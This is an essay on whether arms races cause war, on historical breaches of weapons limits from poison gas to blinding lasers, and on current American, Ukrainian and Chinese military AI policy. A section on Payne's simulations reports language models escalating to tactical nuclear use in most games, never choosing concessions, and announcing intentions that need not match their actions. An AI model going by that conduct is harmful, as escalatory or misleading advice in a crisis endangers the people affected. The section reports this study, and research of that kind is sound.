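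All three studies left out races that prevented disputes from starting. Suppose 100 pairs of racing states have 10 disputes and 3 wars, while 100 other pairs have 40 disputes and 4 wars. Disputes between racing states turn into wars three times as often, yet the racing states have fewer wars. To avoid this problem, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, identified arms races between long-standing rivals from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. They found that races were associated with more disputes and more wars, and found no sign that races deterred either. This seriously weakens the claim that arming keeps the peace, at least when both sides arm.

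### Whether states arm because they expect war

A link between arms races and wars doesn't show that the races cause the wars, because governments buy weapons when they expect to fight. Wallace himself claimed only that arms races were at least an early warning of war. Crescenzi and Diehl, in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (1998), replied to Sample that researchers still had to work out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious.

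An invented example shows how a spurious link between arms races and war could arise. Suppose there are 100 disputes between bitter rivals, 25% of which become wars, and 200 between milder rivals, 5% of which do. Racing has no effect on these odds, but bitter rivals race before 60 of their disputes and milder rivals before 20 of theirs. Of the 80 disputes that follow a race, 16 (20%) become wars, compared with 19 (9%) of the other 220. These figures are similar to Sample's, although the races in the example cause no wars.

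Gibler and his co-authors tried to rule this out with a statistical model that treats the start of a dispute and its escalation to war as separate processes, and arms races were still associated with both. In 2011 Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl reexamined whether lasting rivalry explains both the races and the wars. No statistical method can fully answer that question, because researchers can measure how much two governments distrust each other only through their actions, including arming.

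In *Anticipating War?* (2016), Sample returned to the problem by testing the "steps-to-war" theory, which holds that territorial disputes are the most dangerous kind but seldom lead to war unless governments take further steps that make it more likely, such as arming. She found that states do anticipate war, but considered this theoretically trivial where the war arose from a continuing territorial conflict. Two countries that have quarrelled over the same land for years can easily see that they might fight over it. Taiwan is the subject of such a dispute, so American and Chinese planners who expect a possible war there and arm for it may still be making it more likely.

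If governments spend more when they expect to fight, the figures should exaggerate how often spending leads to conflict. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) examined 161 countries over 75 years and still found no rise in conflict in the two or three years after spending went up. Ten years after a 12% increase, about the size of a typical yearly change, conflict was 2% less likely. Countries were in conflict in 26% of the years studied, so this is a fall of about half a percentage point.

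This only slightly supports deterrence between great powers. The fall in conflict was mainly a fall in civil wars, and in autocracies the same increase in military spending went with a slightly higher risk of conflict. When Benmelech and Monteiro looked at pairs of countries, higher joint spending went with less conflict only if they counted indirect fighting, such as arming the other side's enemies. Economic growth could also explain part of the result, because it pays for bigger armies and may make civil war less likely. And a country can spend more without being in a race, so these findings don't contradict Sample's.

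Glaser's *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* asks instead whether building up arms is a state's best way to be secure. If it is, the danger comes from the state's situation, and refusing to arm would leave it worse off. If the state arms because of lobbying at home or a mistaken view of its rival, the build-up creates a danger that better policy would have avoided. This is a sensible way to judge a race, but a government in the middle of one rarely knows which case it is in, even when it is as sure as Britain was in 1909 that it needed eight dreadnoughts.

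### What AI might add

The statistics mostly cover armies, battleships and missiles. AI could change the risk of war in ways they don't capture, by speeding up the race or making a crisis harder to manage.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, consider how smaller wars might draw in the great powers. They think these wars are likely to speed up military AI competition, because armies can test AI in combat and others can copy what works. They are uncertain whether faster competition makes a great-power war more likely, and think it depends partly on whether the new technology favours attack or defence. When they include other routes to war, such as disinformation and the pull of alliances, they judge that more small wars would probably raise the risk of a great-power war as AI advances. They estimate only the direction of these effects, which could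 be small.

For direct escalation, they multiply four quantities:

rate of smaller wars × share that draw in great powers × share that then escalate × (1 − share that leaders defuse)

The last term matters most when leaders usually succeed. If the share of these crises they defuse falls from 99% to 98%, the risk of a great-power war doubles. Kempkey and her co-authors argue that leaders kept the Cold War from becoming open war by managing a high risk well, though sometimes they barely succeeded. Leaders could talk to each other directly, had hours to decide, and knew roughly what the other side would treat as grounds for nuclear war. AI could leave them less time to decide, although it might also help them manage a crisis.

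Time to check a warning can keep a leader from acting on a false alarm. Suppose that in a tense week a leader thinks there is a 1% chance of attack on a given day. The warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one in a thousand days without an attack. If the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is about 91%. If a second, independent check that is right 99% of the time then finds nothing, the chance drops to about 9%. A leader who has to respond before the second check will probably treat a false alarm as real.

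The calculation also shows how a race can make the same warning system more dangerous by changing what the leader believes about the rival. In a calmer year, when the leader thinks the chance of attack on a given day is only one in ten thousand, the first alarm means a 9% chance of a real attack instead of 91%.

Automated weapons could make it harder to tell an accident from an attack. If a naval drone fires by mistake, its owner may know at once that the software failed, while the other side sees only an attack. An apology might help, but a government that had planned the attack would also call it an accident. The owner could prove its case by handing over the drone's code and records, but it would be very reluctant to do so during an arms race.

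AI might also make a government fear for its nuclear deterrent, even if a disarming strike remained as difficult as Fearon expects. The 1987 editors saw a similar danger in President Reagan's "Star Wars" plan for a missile shield. They asked whether the Soviet Union might attack to stop the shield if it saw no diplomatic way out and doubted it could keep up. The Soviet Union didn't attack, but the shield never came close to working.

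A frightened government might automate its retaliation. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that Schwartz and Horowitz found nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more believable because they leave people less control. That loss of control could make the government's deterrent more convincing, but it could also make an accident harder to stop.

### Nuclear crises between AI models

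Payne, of King's College London, also tested how AI models behave in a nuclear crisis. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and notified only that player.

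At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war only once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when simulated accidents pushed already extreme choices to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when losing. Threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance.

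Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. In games without a deadline, it usually held back, and it lost every time. In games with one, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75%. The deadlines set when a game would end, so a player about to lose on the last turn had little reason not to gamble. They did not shorten the time for each decision, so these results are not evidence about leaders who have only minutes to think. Payne also notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from the rest of each scenario.

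These games show very little about how governments would behave. The models had no cities to lose, no allies or voters to answer to, and no future after the final turn. Each game also had to have a winner, whereas real governments can both decide that a crisis isn't worth a war. Nikita Khrushchev backed down in 1962, when he withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba.

The results matter more for governments that might ask such models for advice. Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. A model that never suggests a concession would give poor advice in a real crisis, especially if the opposing government used a similar model.

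## When one side crosses an ethical line: gas, submarines, bombing and germ weapons

Part of the argument that the AI race escalates is that when one power drops an ethical limit, such as a rule that a person must approve every attack, the others have to drop it too. British ministers said much the same about poison gas in 1915. Governments have since faced similar choices over submarines, bombers, germ weapons and lasers, and they only sometimes followed the country that broke the limit.

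### How a breach can spread

A breach can spread through military need, if a country that keeps to the limit would lose to one that doesn't. It can also spread through reciprocity, because many limits are promises to hold back only as long as the other side does. Finally, a breach can weaken the stigma attached to a weapon, because the first user takes most of the blame and later users can point to the precedent.

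Only military need forces a government to act. Reciprocity permits it to use the weapon, and a weaker stigma reduces the condemnation it would face, so a government that already wanted the weapon can treat either as an excuse. Evidence that it planned to use the weapon before the breach, or could have protected itself in some other way, suggests that it was not acting from need.

An example with invented numbers shows when following makes sense. Suppose a weapon does 6 points of harm to the side it hits and is worth 4 to its user, but breaking the limit costs the user 2 in lost friends and public disgust. If neither side uses it, both get 0. A country that used it first would gain 2 if its rival did not reply and lose 4 if it did, so it should hold back if it thinks a reply is more than one-third likely. Once the rival has gone first, the country faces a different choice:

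| Situation after the rival's breach | Hold back | Follow | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful weapon, weak stigma (worth 4, costs 2) | −6 | −4 | Follow |
| Weapon of little use (worth 1, costs 2) | −6 | −7 | Hold back |
| Useful weapon, strong stigma (worth 4, costs 5) | −6 | −7 | Hold back |
| Useful weapon, weak stigma, but the rival has done only 2 points of harm so far and would do 6 if provoked | −2 | −4 | Hold back |

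If the rival is already using the weapon as heavily as it can, the country loses 6 whether or not it follows, so that loss is no reason to follow. It should follow only if using the weapon would benefit it. Reciprocity works through fear of retaliation, and the country no longer has that fear. If the rival has so far used the weapon sparingly, the country still has to fear heavier use, so a small breach need not end all restraint.

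The other two mechanisms change the numbers. A country that would otherwise have held back would follow if a precedent cut the stigma from 5 to 2. It would also follow if an attack raised the weapon's value from 1 to 4, perhaps because its army could no longer hold its line without hitting back in the same way.

Whether a country should use gas also depends on the enemy's gas masks, which reduce what gas can achieve. The country's own masks reduce only what it suffers. If the enemy's masks are good enough to cut the value of gas from 4 to 1, the country does better to hold back even if the enemy uses gas.

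### Gas at Ypres and Loos

On 22 April 1915, Germany released chlorine gas near Ypres in Belgium. The Hague Declaration of 1899 had banned gas-filled projectiles but not gas in canisters, and Germany exploited this loophole, according to Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). But Sir Edward Grey told Parliament on 4 May that Germany had broken the rules of war "with deliberate purpose and after careful preparation" (Hansard, *Asphyxiating gases use by Germans*, 1915).

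Two weeks later Lord Kitchener, the secretary of state for war, announced that Britain and France would reply with "similar methods". He argued from military need, saying this would remove the "enormous and unjustifiable disadvantage" their troops would otherwise face (Hansard (1915)). The Marquess of Lansdowne, replying for the opposition, added an argument from reciprocity when he spoke of "suitable reprisals".

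The need was real, but less desperate than Kitchener implied. In the same speech he said that Canadian troops had held their position through the gas and that later German attacks at Ypres had all failed. The National Library of New Zealand's *Use of Poisonous Gases* reports that in July the chemist Vivian Lewes told a London audience that the army's new respirators worked well. He thought that gas had succeeded mainly through surprise and that the Germans were fully prepared for a reply. But Scharre and Lamberth point out that a soldier in a gas mask sees, breathes and shoots less well. An army that never used gas would have let enemy soldiers go without masks except during their own gas attacks.

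Britain first used gas on 25 September 1915 at Loos, five months after the German gas attack at Ypres. In *Sir John French's ninth despatch (Loos)* (1915), the British commander wrote that he had been "compelled to resort to similar methods" and that the gas had met with "marked success". History of War's *Battle of Loos, 25 September-14 October 1915* calls the gas a great disappointment, because much of the chlorine stayed between the lines or drifted back over the British.

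Gas is still the best example for the claim that when one side crosses an ethical line, the other follows. Kitchener described his troops as utterly unprepared for gas, and Britain would probably not have used it in 1915 if Germany hadn't. But "compelled" is too strong, since the British army held out for five months without using it.

### Submarines, from 1917 to 1941

The laws of war at sea required a warship to stop an unarmed merchant ship, search it and see to the crew's safety before sinking it. *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* (Gay, 2026) explains that submarines could hardly obey because they relied on stealth instead of armour, and one that surfaced to search a ship could easily be rammed or shelled. Britain increased this danger by sending out armed ships disguised as unarmed merchant ships.

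Germany decided in the winter of 1916–17 to sink ships around Britain without warning. It justified this partly as a response to Britain's blockade, which it thought already broke the law by stopping neutral trade with Germany. But when Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff (1916) made the case to the army on 22 December, in *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare*, he argued almost entirely from shipping and grain. About 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain. He expected submarines to sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million in five months, and to scare away another 1.2 million tons of neutral shipping. Britain would then lose 39% of its traffic just as it was running short of grain, and would have to ask for peace. If submarines kept to the rules, he expected them to remove only about 18%.

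Germany was under real pressure from a long war against richer enemies, and it used the blockade as an excuse for unrestricted submarine warfare, which Holtzendorff thought would win the war. He knew that it might bring in the United States, but thought American help would come too late to matter.

At first the submarines sank ships at least as fast as the navy had promised, but losses fell after Britain began to send merchant ships in protected convoys. Breaking the limit did Germany far more harm than Holtzendorff had allowed for. The United States declared war on 6 April 1917, and Germany lost the following year.

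Twenty-four years later, the United States did the same. At 5:52 p.m. Eastern time on 7 December 1941, the day Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the head of the US Navy ordered "Unrestricted Air and Submarine Warfare" against Japan, according to HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*. The admiral commanding the Asiatic Fleet had given a similar order two hours after the first Japanese strike (Naval Submarine League's *The US Decision to Conduct*).

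These orders came too quickly to be a response to anything Japanese submarines had done. In 1935 an American officer, Hyman Rickover, had published an essay arguing that the old rules were impractical for submarines and that navies would abandon them whatever the treaties said. Months before Pearl Harbor, the Naval War College and experienced submariners were pressing for unrestricted warfare, as Doughty (2016) recounts in a review of Joel Ira Holwitt's history of the decision. StrategyPage's *Execute against Japan* concludes that Holwitt has thoroughly refuted the idea that Pearl Harbor alone caused the decision.

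Pearl Harbor therefore gave the US Navy an occasion to begin a submarine campaign it had already planned. Germany's example probably mattered more because it showed what submarines could do to an island that depended on imports than because it set a precedent.

The precedent mattered more in court after the war, when the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg tried Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines. His lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, obtained written answers from the American admiral Chester Nimitz and offered them in evidence on 2 July 1946 (Robert H. Jackson Center). Kranzbühler argued that the German campaign was legal because the Americans had interpreted the submarine rules in the same way (Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz*).

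The judges rejected his conclusion but took account of his evidence. Their judgment, which the history website TracesOfWar reproduces, found that Dönitz's orders had violated the rules, because a commander who could not rescue a crew was not allowed to sink the ship. But the court did not base his sentence on these violations, because the Allies had done the same. It cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and Nimitz's statement that his own submarines had fought without restriction from the first day. Dönitz went to prison for ten years on other grounds.

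### The bombing of cities

On 1 September 1939 President Roosevelt asked the countries at war not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, provided their enemies also refrained. Britain, France and Germany agreed. German aircraft nevertheless bombed Warsaw that month and Rotterdam the following May. Poland and the Netherlands could do little to bomb German cities in return.

Hitler was more careful with Britain. Scharre and Lamberth write that he did not at first order attacks on British cities because he feared that Britain would bomb German cities in return. On the night of 24 August 1940, German bombers hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the next night and could present the raid as a reply. Germany could say the same of the Blitz, its long bombing campaign against London and other cities, which began on 7 September.

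Britain's later bombing of German cities came from a kind of military need rather than from retaliation for the Blitz. In August 1941 a British study of aerial photographs found that only about one in three bombers recorded as having attacked their targets had come within five miles of them. The bombers could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city, and Britain had few other ways to strike Germany directly. In February 1942 a new directive told Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. The Blitz made this policy easier to defend in public.

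In the Pacific, the United States had even less reason to fear retaliation. Japan had bombed Chinese cities for years, but it had almost no means of bombing American ones. On the night of 9 March 1945, American bombers burned much of Tokyo and killed perhaps 100,000 people.

The rule was also hard to apply. It allowed bombing of some targets but not others, so a crew over a blacked-out city at night could break it by accident, and the people below could not tell whether the crew had meant to. Scharre and Lamberth argue that rules of this kind on bombing and submarines failed partly because navies and air forces found them hard to follow in practice.

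### Why armies did not use gas in the Second World War

The main powers did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, although all had prepared to do so. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas and germ weapons in war, but Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it. According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, the Soviet Union treated the protocol as a promise not to use such weapons first.

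Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 and Japan used it in China, yet neither Germany nor Britain used it in battle during the Second World War. One country's use of gas therefore does not always weaken the stigma enough for others to follow. The victims in Ethiopia and China could not retaliate with gas. Germany murdered people with gas in its death camps for years, but never used it against a power that could retaliate with gas.

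Fear of retaliation therefore mattered much more than stigma, at least for Germany. That fear was partly mistaken. German chemists had discovered nerve agents, which are far deadlier than chlorine, and German experts wrongly assumed that the Allies had them too. Overestimating the enemy often speeds up an arms race, but here it helped keep the limit on gas in place.

The Geneva Protocol's ban on gas seems to have mattered little. Italy ratified it and then used gas in Ethiopia, while the United States did not use gas in the Second World War even though it did not ratify the protocol until 1975.

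### The Soviet germ weapons programme

On 25 November 1969 the United States announced an end to its offensive germ weapons programme, and it destroyed its stocks in 1971–72. Britain had proposed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union and the United States dropped a ban on research and a provision for inspections from the final version, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972. The Soviet leadership had already approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971.

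The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities. Seven or eight were reserve factories that together could have begun producing thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of being ordered to.

One explanation is that Soviet leaders thought they were following the United States. The FBI and the US Army had fed the Soviet Union false information about American weapons since 1965. After the 1969 announcement, they used a double agent to suggest that a secret germ programme was continuing, and they stopped only in mid-1971. In a 2012 book, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas called this "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The book also says that the Soviet Union appears to have made more of an anthrax weapon because it wrongly believed the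 United States was doing so, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

Two years later Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He had interviewed former officials and scientists from the programme, and the Central Committee documents he had seen never mentioned the deception. But those documents dated only from 1986 onwards, so they are weak evidence about 1971. The two accounts are also compatible, because a false belief could have increased output of one weapon without being the reason for the whole programme.

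The Soviet programme began in 1928, when by Leitenberg's account no other country had one, which also suggests that the Soviet Union was not just following others. If some officials did believe the American story, it probably gave them a better argument for what they already wanted to do.

The convention had no inspections that could have corrected such a belief. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats the convention as a warning about agreements that are hard to verify, and predicts that military software will be even harder to verify. When verification is weak, one side may cheat without being caught, or may cheat because it wrongly suspects the other of cheating.

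The American response fits the escalation argument even less well. In October 1989 the director of a major Soviet germ laboratory defected to Britain, and his information left little doubt about the violation. American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government to stop as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. President Mikhail Gorbachev denied the programme's existence, although he knew about it. The United States still did not resume making germ weapons, because they were worth too little to it to justify following the Soviet Union. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Leitenberg found no evidence that Soviet germ weapons could reach the American mainland outside Alaska.

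### Blinding lasers

Governments banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had deployed them widely. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring the use of lasers against people illegal, but most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross then held four meetings of experts and campaigned for a ban, as its lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck describes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). At a preparatory meeting in January 1995, only the United States opposed a new treaty.

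That spring the Chinese company Norinco offered a portable laser for sale at an arms fair, with a leaflet advertising its power to injure the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people permanently from up to a kilometre away. Doubtful governments took these weapons as evidence that the danger was real and would spread, whereas the logic of an arms race would have led each country to hurry to deploy its weapon first. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American weapons in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in July. On 1 September he announced that the United States would prohibit lasers designed to blind and would support a treaty. Governments adopted it on 13 October.

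The ban came into force on 30 July 1998 (Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998)) and has 109 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. It has held well so far. Inter Press Service described earlier reports of laser weapons in the Iran–Iraq war and in Yugoslavia as unsubstantiated.

The ban on blinding lasers is an easy case because armies gave up little. They can still use lasers to measure distances, guide weapons and temporarily dazzle an enemy, and the treaty does not cover blindness that these uses cause by accident. It also does not stop countries from developing or stockpiling blinding lasers, and it provides no way to check what they have (Federation of American Scientists). Rivals accepted a limit they couldn't verify because an enemy who cheated would gain very little.

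### Why some limits held

The cases differ in several ways at once. The entries below are rough judgements about how things looked to the governments involved.

| Case | Value of the weapon | Fear of a reply in kind | Could others see a breach? | Was the line clear? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, 1915 | High at first | None for Britain, already under attack | Yes | No | Britain followed |
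| Submarines, 1917 and 1941 | Very high | Low | Yes | Yes, but hard to obey | Both navies broke the rules |
| Bombing of cities, 1940–45 | High | High in 1940, lower later | Yes | No | Britain and the US followed |
| Germ weapons after 1972 | Uncertain | Low | No | Yes, except on research | The Soviet Union cheated and the US did not follow |
| Gas in battle, 1939–45 | Moderate | High | Yes | Yes | The main powers held back |
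| Blinding lasers | Low | Moderate | Partly | Yes | The limit held |

Gas is the best comparison, because the weapon was much the same in both world wars but the result was different. By 1939 every major army had masks and stocks of gas, so a country that used it first could expect less surprise and certain retaliation. "No gas" was also a simpler rule than the Hague ban on gas-filled projectiles. Scharre and Lamberth argue that complete bans on a weapon tend to last longer than rules about how to use it, and that "no AI" could never be as clear a rule as "no gas".

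It is less clear how much it helps if others can see a breach. Everyone could see the gas at Ypres and the bombs on London, and the breaches spread anyway. When a breach is visible, the other side can punish it, but that discourages cheating only if the cheater has something to lose. Countries considering gas in 1939 had something to lose, but the United States did not when it broke the rules on submarine warfare in 1941.

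Scharre and Lamberth consider a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want to limit it. Nuclear weapons, for example, are more horrible than gas, but the states that have them keep them because they are so effective. The cases here mostly fit this view, but military value can't explain everything, since gas was still useful in 1939. There are also too few cases to separate the effect of military value from that of fear, and it is easy to judge a weapon useless after armies have chosen not to use it.

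A government's decision to use a weapon depends on how valuable it believes the weapon to be, and that belief can be badly wrong. Holtzendorff was sure that unrestricted submarine warfare would win the First World War for Germany by August 1917, but it helped Germany lose. A government that believes a weapon will win the war may not wait for its enemy to use it first.

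## Whether limits on military AI are giving way now

The most disputed limit on military AI is human control over the use of force, and American officials worried that a rival would abandon it first. In March 2016 Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defence, said that the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete. A few months earlier, he had suggested that authoritarian governments would be drawn to full automation because they don't trust their people. Work's own policy was that machines would not decide to kill, though he allowed exceptions where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber and electronic warfare.

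In July 2017, General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the American armed forces, told senators that the Pentagon faced a "raging debate" over whether to take people out of the decision to kill. He called this problem the "Terminator conundrum". He wanted to keep people in the decision, but he also wanted to study weapons that choose their own targets, because rivals might build them and the United States would need to know their weaknesses. An army that can jam or deceive such weapons has less need to copy them, much as good gas masks weakened the case for retaliating with gas.

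Both men expected the pressure to come from abroad. Some limits have loosened since then, but rivals' conduct explains only part of the change.

### What the Pentagon's rule requires

American policy has never required a person to approve every attack. The main rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a version from 2012. It requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to a weapon's use. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that "appropriate" is meant to be flexible. A person who decides when, where and why to use a weapon may have exercised enough judgment, even if the weapon then picks its own targets. The Pentagon nevertheless claimed, in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI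 Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

Whether the directive's strictest requirements apply depends on who selects the target. If an operator marks a tank on a screen and the drone finishes the attack alone after the radio link fails, the directive treats the drone as semi-autonomous, because a person chose the tank. The drone is still semi-autonomous if the operator chooses a particular column of tanks and the drone decides which one to hit. But if the operator sends the drone to patrol an area and attack any tank of a certain model, the drone is autonomous, because a tank model is a type of target, not a specific group.

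An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. They check, among other things, that it will stop or get further instructions if it can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. Some weapons are exempt from this review, such as supervised systems that shoot down missiles aimed at bases and ships. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for "urgent military need". The directive does not cover cyberweapons, mines or software that isn't part of a weapon.

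The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on both what a weapon can do and how the armed forces intend to use it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons technically capable of full autonomy are semi-autonomous only by policy. The armed forces could therefore drop the limit on these weapons without building anything new, and a rival would find it very hard to tell whether they had.

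Outsiders can't easily judge how well the review works. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. It now sends Congress an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and must notify Congress of any waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought the 2023 revision mostly helped weapons developers by making the process clearer.

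### The order to rewrite the rule

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), includes the argument Work had anticipated, accusing competitors of using AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The deadline fell on 3 September, but no new version appears to have been published, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force.

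The memorandum cites no country or weapon as evidence, and most of it concerns problems at home. Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for depending on single suppliers. He also required military AI to be reliable and controllable, so a new directive might change the reviews more than that requirement. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns about a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

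Congress has moved partly in the opposite direction. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require that operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that the weapons record how they selected targets. It would also forbid using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, though not in choosing nuclear targets. The Republican majority accepted this text, which came largely from two Democrats.

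The same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it wanted more autonomous weapons, but under firmer rules. In August, Just Security wrote that the final bill was increasingly likely to include substantial measures on military AI. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to adopt such measures.

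The Pentagon isn't waiting for Congress to pass the bill. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. It is due to begin work by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the officials in charge expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has. Their stated aim is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and win "the cost exchange", meaning that weapons should cost less than what they destroy. This aim draws on the fighting in Ukraine, and an army could pursue it while people still chose every target.

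Rivals' conduct has therefore affected American policy mainly as a justification that officials cite. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have said the United States may be "compelled" to develop lethal autonomous weapons if competitors do, but they have not publicly confirmed whether the country already has such weapons. Impatience with bureaucracy influenced the 2026 orders at least as much as anything a rival is known to have done.

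### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best place to look for a limit giving way under pressure, because both sides have strong reasons to automate. At the start of the war, pilots flew most small attack drones by watching a video feed. Jamming could cut the link between pilot and drone, often in the last few hundred metres, where the drone flies low and the signal is weakest. From 2023, developers on both sides added software that keeps a drone on course for a target after it loses contact with the pilot.

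In 2025 Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. An army would then need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. A commander short of drones and trained pilots would want this software even if the enemy had nothing like it.

In most of these attacks a pilot still chooses the target, so the Pentagon's directive would class the drones as semi-autonomous, but a few drones have more autonomy. In the autumn of 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said that its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and had been used on a small scale to attack without human oversight. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. Saker had a product to sell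 and Ukrainian intelligence was describing an enemy weapon, so neither claim is strong evidence of how often such attacks happen.

Imitation probably played a smaller part than jamming. In January 2023, well before the reports about the V2U, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". Each side recovers the other's crashed drones and copies useful parts, which has surely sped up the work. But both armies faced the same jamming and would probably have looked for similar solutions without seeing each other's.

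Russia and Ukraine also found a way around jamming that kept the pilot in control. In 2024 Russia began using large numbers of drones that unroll a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. Jamming doesn't affect the cable, and the pilot sees a clear picture all the way to the target. Ukraine soon built its own, so in this case copying an enemy spread a technology that preserved human control.

The cables add weight, limit range and can snag or break, and every drone still needs a pilot. Both armies needed a defence against jamming, but that doesn't show that either had to let machines choose whom to attack. Still, the step from finishing an attack on its own to choosing the target is small for a drone, because one that can follow a tank through smoke already has much of the software it needs to find one.

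### What is known about China

If the United States is following China's example, it has little evidence of what that example is. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no record of how its forces use autonomous weapons in battle. The Congressional Research Service still lists the state of competitors' lethal autonomous weapons as a question for Congress.

China's diplomatic position is less strict than it sounds. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. Under its definition, a weapon counted as fully autonomous only if nobody could stop it once it had started, it killed indiscriminately, and it could learn to exceed human expectations. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China very little.

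Some Chinese companies have advertised more practical autonomous weapons. In November 2019 Mark Esper, then the American defence secretary, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones they described as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. The companies evidently saw a market for such weapons, but their advertising doesn't show that the drones worked as described or that China's own army used them without human control. American intelligence agencies may know more than the government has published.

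Chinese planners have a similar problem. They can read that American policy allows autonomous weapons, but they can't see which ones have passed review or which semi-autonomous weapons could become autonomous on command. Each side can therefore suspect that the other has already dropped the limit. Governments could then relax human control in response to a breach that never happened, much as Britain built eight dreadnoughts in 1909 partly in response to German ships that did not exist.

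### Companies that supply the software

AI companies have set limits of their own, and some have dropped them. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google removed the promise from its principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, justified the new principles by citing global competition for AI leadership and arguing that democracies should lead.

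Google did not point to any particular foreign weapon, and its commercial rivals had already loosened their limits on military use. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta had opened its models to American defence agencies that November. Google's Gemini was later the first model on GenAI.mil, the platform the Pentagon launched in December 2025. The timing suggests that Google was motivated at least as much by competition for government work as by fear of China.

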